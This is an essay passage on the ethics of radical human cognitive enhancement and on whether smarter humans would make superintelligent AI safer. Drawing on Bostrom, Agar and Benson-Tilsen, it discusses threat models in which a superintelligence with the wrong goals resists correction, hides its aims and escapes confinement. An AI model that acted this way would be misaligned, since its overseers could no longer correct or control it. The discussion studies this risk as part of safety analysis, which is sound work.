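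Bostrom and Agar also disagree about who can judge the value of radical enhancement. Bostrom has noticed, on what he admits is anecdotal evidence, that gifted people seem at least as eager as others to improve their gifts. This suggests to him that further gains stay valuable at the top of the human range and probably beyond it. Agar thinks people should consult an ideal version of their present selves. In his example, a drunk person deciding whether to drive should ask what they would want if they were sober and well informed, not what a posthuman driver would want.

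### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of California electricity customers in which 60.2% of those with reliable service preferred their existing combination of reliability and price, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among the customers with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

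The test is to consider the opposite change. Someone who thinks that raising average intelligence by ten IQ points would be bad should ask whether lowering it by ten would be good. If they reject both, they have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Sometimes there is good reason to keep the present level. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would require new clothes and buildings and bring no obvious benefit.

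In a second version, the double reversal test, a hypothetical poison in the water supply lowers everyone's IQ by five points, and doctors cancel the loss with a gene therapy that permanently adds five. Years later the poison disappears, and the average rises to five points above its original level. Hardly anyone would want to add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

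Their argument is strong for small changes but weaker for large ones. They concede in a footnote that the test gives "a less definite verdict" when the change is very large, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. Suppose a society would do best with an average IQ of 130, and worse the further it was from that. Raising the average from 100 to 110 would be an improvement, but raising it to 225 would leave the society 95 points from the best level instead of 30. Someone in that society would be right to reject both a jump to 225 and a large fall.

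Agar's view fits this pattern. He welcomes moderate gains, so he isn't defending the status quo, and he gives a reason why further gains would do harm. His reason may be wrong, but the reversal test can't show that it is.

In another footnote, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy. Twenty-five rounds of five points each would raise the average from 100 to 225, Bostrom's 2009 threshold for a posthuman society. They ask at what point people should resist. The question is hard, but that does not show that 225 is a good level. If the best level were 130, the seventh round would do slight harm, probably too slight for anyone to notice, and each later round would add to it.

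Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof. Agar would put the burden on supporters of radical enhancement. Bronstein (2010) explains in *Book review* that Agar wants them to show that good outcomes are very probable, not merely possible.

### Choosing a state nobody has experienced

Nobody can meet that demand by describing what radical enhancement is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if, like having a first child, it teaches people something they can learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which they judge it. People therefore have to choose whether to have the experience without knowing what the result will be like or whether to judge it by their present or future values.

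Blackford points out that people make such choices all the time, and that their present values usually include some openness to change. But a couple thinking about having children can watch and talk to parents, whereas nobody has yet been radically enhanced. He calls the choice of radical enhancement "doubly unknown" and compares it to a risky adventure. He is sympathetic to radical enhancement but concludes that people should approach it through moderate steps, pausing after each to assess the results.

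Uploading is an exception, because smaller steps may not be available. Agar compares the choice to Pascal's wager. If John Searle is right that a computer model of a mind has no experiences, uploading that destroys the brain kills the person. If Searle is wrong, the person may gain a much longer and richer life. Someone who refuses misses those benefits but certainly survives. The risk is the same however much intelligence the person gains, even if they gain none.

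*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) describes a detailed gradual program. One generation would receive a moderate enhancement, and society would wait until the new upper limit seemed normal before taking the next step. People would vote at each stage on whether to continue, and they would stop if the only enhancement available was a radical one. Later generations would receive much of the accumulated improvement before birth or in infancy, before they had settled values or lasting memories.

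Agar's argument about identity depends heavily on the method, because a child born after eleven rounds of embryo selection would have no earlier self to lose. The break would instead come between the child and the parents, who Agar fears would seem stuck forever at the "da-da" stage. Parents with an average IQ would be 125 points behind a child with an IQ of 225. If the same gain took eleven ordinary generations, each would be about 11 points ahead of the one before, and many parents and children differ by that much today.

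Taking small steps would not reduce the total change. Brennan grants that the last generation might care about us no more than we care about *Homo erectus*, but he thinks the progress would be worth it. Each generation would also judge the latest step by values that step had helped to form, so a mistake could be hard to recognize. And people learn from small steps only if they wait to see the results, which eleven laboratory rounds in a row would not allow.

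### A lasting divide

Unequal access to enhancement would widen the gap between groups roughly in proportion to the size of the gain and how long the inequality lasted. If some families gained seven IQ points each generation and married only among themselves, while everyone else gained nothing, the two groups would be 70 points apart after ten generations. If everyone else got the same technology one generation later, the gap would stay at about seven points.

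Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement*, another review of Agar's book, objects that his argument concerns only people who can afford to choose. Bronstein similarly argues that people too poor to avoid malaria would not get to decide whether to stay unenhanced.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to the objection that only the rich could buy an enhancement. They say that anyone who raises it should ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. But they admit that the test fails for people of average welfare, because making such a person better or worse off increases inequality.

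Agar's greater fear applies only to enhancement that passes a threshold. Most people think that rocks have no moral status, that animals have some, and that all persons have the same full status, however clever they are. Agar argues that radical cognitive enhancement might create "post-persons" with a higher status than persons. People now rescue a person from a burning building before a cat, and by the same reasoning they might one day have to rescue a post-person before an ordinary person. Post-persons might also feel entitled to use ordinary people in medical experiments.

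The Notre Dame reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* replies that beings with better moral judgment might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that humans treat animals far too badly, and might therefore treat humans well. The sociologist James Hughes thinks equal citizenship could protect both groups, since any self-aware being with plans for the future would count as a person. Agar doubts this because humans already treat great apes badly. None of them has evidence of how radically enhanced beings would behave, because no such beings exist. The danger doesn't depend on anyone having a higher moral status, however. Blackford points out that cooperation relies on mutual empathy, which could break down if the groups became too different.

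Gradual enhancement would not prevent a divide if some people refused every step, as many Amish communities refuse modern technology. Brennan would let latecomers catch up all at once if they understood the risks, including the risk of no longer being the same person. Agar considers making radical enhancement compulsory, but he would rather ban it.

### Pressure to compete

Small gains can be enough to start a race. A school that admitted the top 2% of children by IQ would take those who score about 131 or more. The table shows the chance that a child of average parents would be admitted, assuming enhancement raises the child's expected IQ but leaves the standard deviation at 15 points.

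| Expected gain | Chance of admission |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 7 points | About 6% |
| 30 points | About 48% |

A gain of seven points nearly triples the chance, so parents would feel some pressure long before enhancement became radical. The pressure then grows faster than the gain, since a 30-point gain is about four times as large but raises the chance by nearly 13 times as much.

If every family did the same, the cutoff would rise and nobody would gain a place. Some critics conclude that the effort would be pointless, but Bostrom and Ord reply that cures and inventions would benefit people whatever their rank. Competition would still make a gradual program harder to keep to. Brennan's plan needs long pauses and the freedom to stop, and a family or country that feared falling behind would be reluctant to pause or stop.

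### Eugenics

The worst abuses in the history of eugenics involved no real gain in intelligence. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized about 60,000 people they considered unfit to have children, and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. These programs did enormous harm because governments acted on prejudice and used force. The danger depends much less on the size of the enhancement than on who chooses it and whether others can refuse.

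In his earlier book, *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Agar defended enhancement chosen by parents, provided it widened their children's options. According to Bronstein, Agar warned even then that parents might make children more alike by pursuing the same "best" traits, or select against dark skin or genes that might influence homosexuality. Parents could do this with modest technology, and the effect would grow as more of them made the same choice.

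A ban on radical enhancement would also require the state to stop some parents from having certain kinds of children. Agar calls the wish to prevent posthumans from existing "mere existential prejudice". He thinks this prejudice is harmless because no posthumans exist to suffer from it, but he concedes that his proposal may carry a taint of racism.

### Errors and consent

The risk of a genetic mistake rises with the number of changes, so it broadly rises with the size of the gain. The number of children affected depends on how many families use the same source. If one laboratory line supplied 10,000 families, an unnoticed harmful variant could reach all their children before the first of them fell ill. There is probably also a threshold at about the sixth round of selection, when the embryos' genomes would leave the range found in living people.

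Adults could face a similar problem in the first trials. Agar argues that few healthy, prosperous people would risk their lives to test radical life extension, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to do it. The same could happen with any treatment that is dangerous to test, whereas researchers can often start a mild drug at a low dose.

No child consents to being conceived or to the genes it inherits, so lack of consent alone does not distinguish radical enhancement from gradual enhancement or ordinary parenthood. Bostrom and Ord point out that parents already influence their children's traits through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, nutrition and upbringing. They ask critics whether less influence would be better. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to think it would, so they accept that his view may pass this test.

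The size of an enhancement matters more when parents have to guess what a child would want. They can be fairly sure that a child would welcome enough iodine, and probably seven extra IQ points. They have much less basis for guessing whether the child would welcome a mind unlike any that has existed. The child also could not go back, because nobody knows how to reverse a thousand genetic changes in a grown brain, whereas an adult who dislikes a stimulant can stop taking it.

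## Would smarter people make advanced AI safer?

A genetic mistake harms the people who carry it, but a mistake in the design of a superintelligent machine could harm everyone at once. Bostrom counts human extinction among the possible results, and he has argued that it may be best to make people smarter before anyone builds such a machine.

### Why the first mistake could be the last

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

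The second half of Bostrom's definition counts it as an existential disaster if people survive but can never become posthuman. A permanent worldwide ban on radical enhancement would therefore qualify, although Agar would presumably welcome it.

Bostrom's list of dangers includes a "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It does this because the goal they gave it left out everything else they cared about, not because it is malicious or stupid.

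His 2014 book turns this example into a general argument, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the book, sets out roughly as follows:

1. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, it would probably seek as many resources as possible, because resources help with nearly everything.
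3. A superintelligence would be able to take control of the Earth's resources, including people.
4. Unless its designers get its goals right, a plausible default outcome is therefore the end of human civilization.

The first step shows only that bad goals are possible, not that developers are likely to produce them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers this kind of reasoning too theoretical. He says people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he should explain what they are.

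People have made most technologies safer by trial and error. Engineers learned from early plane crashes how to build better planes. Bostrom points out that human attitudes to risk come from such disasters, which left survivors who could learn from them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might not allow a second attempt. It would have a reason to resist correction, since new goals would stop it from achieving its present ones, and it might be clever enough to succeed. Bostrom doubts that confining it would work for long, because it would probably notice escape routes that its designers missed. He calls the task of making such a system safe the control problem.

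This argument is strongest for a fast take-off. If AI improves over years, developers can find some errors in weaker systems first. But a method that works on weaker systems may fail on one clever enough to hide its aims.

### Human motives and slow growth

A child from a laboratory-bred embryo would have a human brain and grow up among people. Even with an IQ of 225, that child would probably want friends, comfort and respect, and would be very unlikely to want to convert the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom mentions a similar advantage for whole brain emulations, which would "inherit human motives". But emulations could multiply within hours, while enhanced children would grow up slowly enough for people to notice problems and stop using the technique.

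Human motives do not guarantee safety, since every tyrant in history had them. A brilliant and ruthless person could do more damage than an average one. But many other people would have similar abilities, most of them would have reasons to resist, and the ruthless person could not make a million copies of themselves.

### Competent humans first

In his 2014 essay on the routes to superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that "perhaps the most attractive path" would be to enhance human biological cognition first, for example through genetic engineering, and to improve institutions. He did not think enhancement would let people keep up with machines, whose limits are far beyond those of any brain. Although smarter people would build superintelligence sooner, he thought it would be better on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the transition.

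His reasoning follows a principle he calls differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The principle is based on the assumption that nobody can hold back a profitable technology forever, but that people can influence which technologies arrive first. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

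In 2002 Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation, information technology, surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that reduce many risks at once. At the time he was very worried about tiny self-replicating machines. He thought a superintelligence could help defend against them, but that having the machines first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He finds the whole category ambiguous. Some well-informed people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others tell him they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence their users.

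Cognitive enhancement is ambiguous in the same way. The university's reconstruction uses Bostrom's principle to argue both for slowing enhancement, because it is a path to superintelligence, and against slowing it, because it would help people solve the control problem. Choosing between these arguments requires knowing which effect is larger.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers need 30 years to build superintelligence and 40 years to learn how to control it. Superintelligence would then arrive ten years too early. If smarter researchers doubled the speed of both kinds of work, the times would fall to 15 and 20 years, and superintelligence would still arrive five years too early.

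The order can change if one kind of research depends more on hard thinking than the other. AI developers also have to wait for chips and power stations, and safety may have to wait for laws. Suppose that thinking takes up half of the time needed for AI and 90% of the time needed for safety, and that enhancement doubles the speed of thinking but nothing else:

AI: 15 + 15 ÷ 2 = 22.5 years

safety: 4 + 36 ÷ 2 = 22 years

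| Case | AI arrives | Safety is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | Year 30 | Year 40 | 10 years too late |
| Both twice as fast | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 years too late |
| Safety depends more on thinking (90% against 50%) | Year 22.5 | Year 22 | Just in time |
| AI depends more on thinking (90% against 50%) | Year 16.5 | Year 30 | 13.5 years too late |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also assumes that work on control has a definite end. But it shows why Bostrom could favor enhancement even if it brought superintelligence sooner, and why the same enhancement could make things worse. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so progress in AI may depend less on human thinking than it did in 2014. In this model, that strengthens the case for enhancement, provided there is still time for it.

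### Benson-Tilsen's case

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification would lower the risk from AI. He assumes that any superhuman AI would kill everyone unless researchers first solve alignment, the problem of giving it goals that are good for people. He admits that he favors amplification partly in deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommends it as a way to avoid this outcome.

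He begins with a version of the reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help.

His strongest argument is that building a safe superintelligence depends more on insight than building an unsafe one does. A careless developer can try one design after another, learning from each failure, until something powerful works. A developer who wants a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so has to understand the problem in advance. If so, greater intelligence helps careful developers more than careless ones, as in the third row of the table.

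He also expects amplification to weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and aging, people would have less reason to gamble on a machine to do it. He acknowledges elsewhere that this effect is probably not very large, because many developers want money, power or status.

Finally, he thinks that smarter AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger. A commenter on his second article doubted this because, on the standard curve, roughly 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Another commenter thought that number was too high, but a smaller one would not change the point much. Häggström similarly warns that high intelligence, at least within the human range, doesn't reliably protect people from believing what suits them.

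### His own counterarguments

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons why amplification might instead raise the risk. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause".

Several of them suggest that AI research would benefit more than safety research. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large data centers, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Blue research depends most on brilliant people, so amplification would speed it up the most. It is also harder to regulate, because a few people with ordinary computers can do it. Red research would gain indirectly, since it has the money and status to recruit the cleverest graduates.

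Alignment research might benefit less from the same talent. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel and combine their discoveries, while alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they can work on the next. Many of the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Alignment may therefore benefit only from a few extremely able people, whereas AI development also benefits from many people who are somewhat smarter than average.

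Smarter people might hardly speed up changes in law and public opinion. Explaining the danger to politicians takes patience and repetition more than genius, and most politicians would be unenhanced adults. If AI research got much faster and regulation did not, developers might escape control altogether.

Other counterarguments are that enhanced people might become overconfident, or form a close group whose members all make the same mistake. Parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to break rules, and pass that attitude on to their children. Amplification aimed at IQ might also make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

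His general reply is that if society turns extra intelligence into extra danger, it has a serious flaw, and fixing that flaw will itself take intelligence. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't address the objection about timing. If amplification speeds up AI at once and improves society only later, the improvement could come too late. The same reply could also be made to almost any objection, so it is weak evidence that amplification is safe.

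The reversal test doesn't settle the matter either. Benson-Tilsen himself notes that institutions have adapted to present levels of ability, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. On balance, his argument about one-shot problems is a good reason to want a small number of very able and careful alignment researchers. It is less convincing as an argument for amplifying everyone, which is the policy he defends because he considers restricting access unfair and impractical.

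### Whether the children would grow up in time

Genetic enhancement can't help if superintelligence arrives while the enhanced children are still at school. The simple model's favorable case assumes that enhanced researchers are available from the start. If they instead begin work in year 26, AI arrives in year 29 and the safety work isn't ready until around year 34.

Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, he writes that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and probably take over the world. But he thinks nobody should be confident that it will come that soon, and he calculates what a faster program would be worth if AGI takes longer.

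Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already, and that enhanced people will make the world safe in year 50. Bringing that date forward to year 40 helps only if AGI would have arrived in between. The chance of this is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of none by year 40 | Reduction in risk from succeeding in year 40 instead of 50 |
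|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 percentage points |

The first two rows use his examples. Even one percentage point matters greatly when the danger is extinction, since 1% of the people alive today is about 80 million. But the benefit is almost zero in the third row, and all three figures hold only if the enhanced generation is certain to succeed. If it had a one-in-five chance of success, the benefit would be a fifth as large.

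His case therefore depends on advanced AI taking a long time to develop. He argues that current systems get most of their abilities from imitating huge amounts of human work and are still poor at forming new concepts. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have weakened that argument considerably, although AI systems still do much worse at open-ended research.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to do it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would work, and each experiment could take months or years, whereas natural variation among living people already provides the data for genetic methods.

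A pause in AI development would provide time for either approach. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, suggest that genetically engineered "supergeniuses" could eventually guide humanity through the transition. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause only postpones the danger unless people use it to develop a lasting solution.

The field attracts little money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant program, planned to give $2–4 million in a 2026 round for human self-enhancement and empowerment, with Benson-Tilsen among the people recommending grants. Alphabet's planned spending on AI infrastructure and related projects for the same year is about 50,000 times $4 million. Benson-Tilsen sees the neglect as an opportunity because one more person or dollar makes more difference in a tiny field, but that holds only if the field can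 produce something in time.

### The cost of waiting

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure aging and disease. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to a player of Russian roulette, who could decline to play.

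The paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

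(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Bostrom gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
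|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each year's fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 50% risk that falls by 10% becomes 45% after a year. Waiting that year is worthwhile because the risk drops by five percentage points while only about 2.5% of people die. As the risk shrinks, each further year of research removes less of it, until the deaths outweigh the gain. In the model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, even though the risk is still about 19%.

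In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study that system directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

His numbers can also be used to estimate the harm of waiting for a generation of enhanced researchers. At the model's death rate, only about 52% of the people alive today would survive another 26 years. Even if these researchers then removed all the risk, waiting would increase average life expectancy only if an immediate launch had more than about a 46% chance of killing everyone.

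### Who counts

The answer changes if future people count. Suppose a trillion more people will live if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone alive today, and could easily justify a wait of 26 years. Bostrom noted a similar conflict earlier in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, writing that the long-term case for openness may depend on whether the aim is to help the present generation or to count future generations equally.

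Bostrom's earlier work helped found the movement that stresses future generations, and Häggström finds it striking that he left them out. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper doesn't determine the best timing all things considered. He had planned to include the other perspective, but set it aside for later work that "might never get done". Häggström thinks this disclaimer isn't enough, because policymakers may act on the half of the analysis that exists.

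He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people who value extra years less the more they already have. In a version of the model that also discounts the future and assumes a better life after the launch, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. But the adjustment is far too small to represent someone who would refuse a 1% risk. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

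The case for building superintelligence quickly also weakens if people can live longer without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, which might be long enough for an enhanced generation to grow up and work on the control problem.
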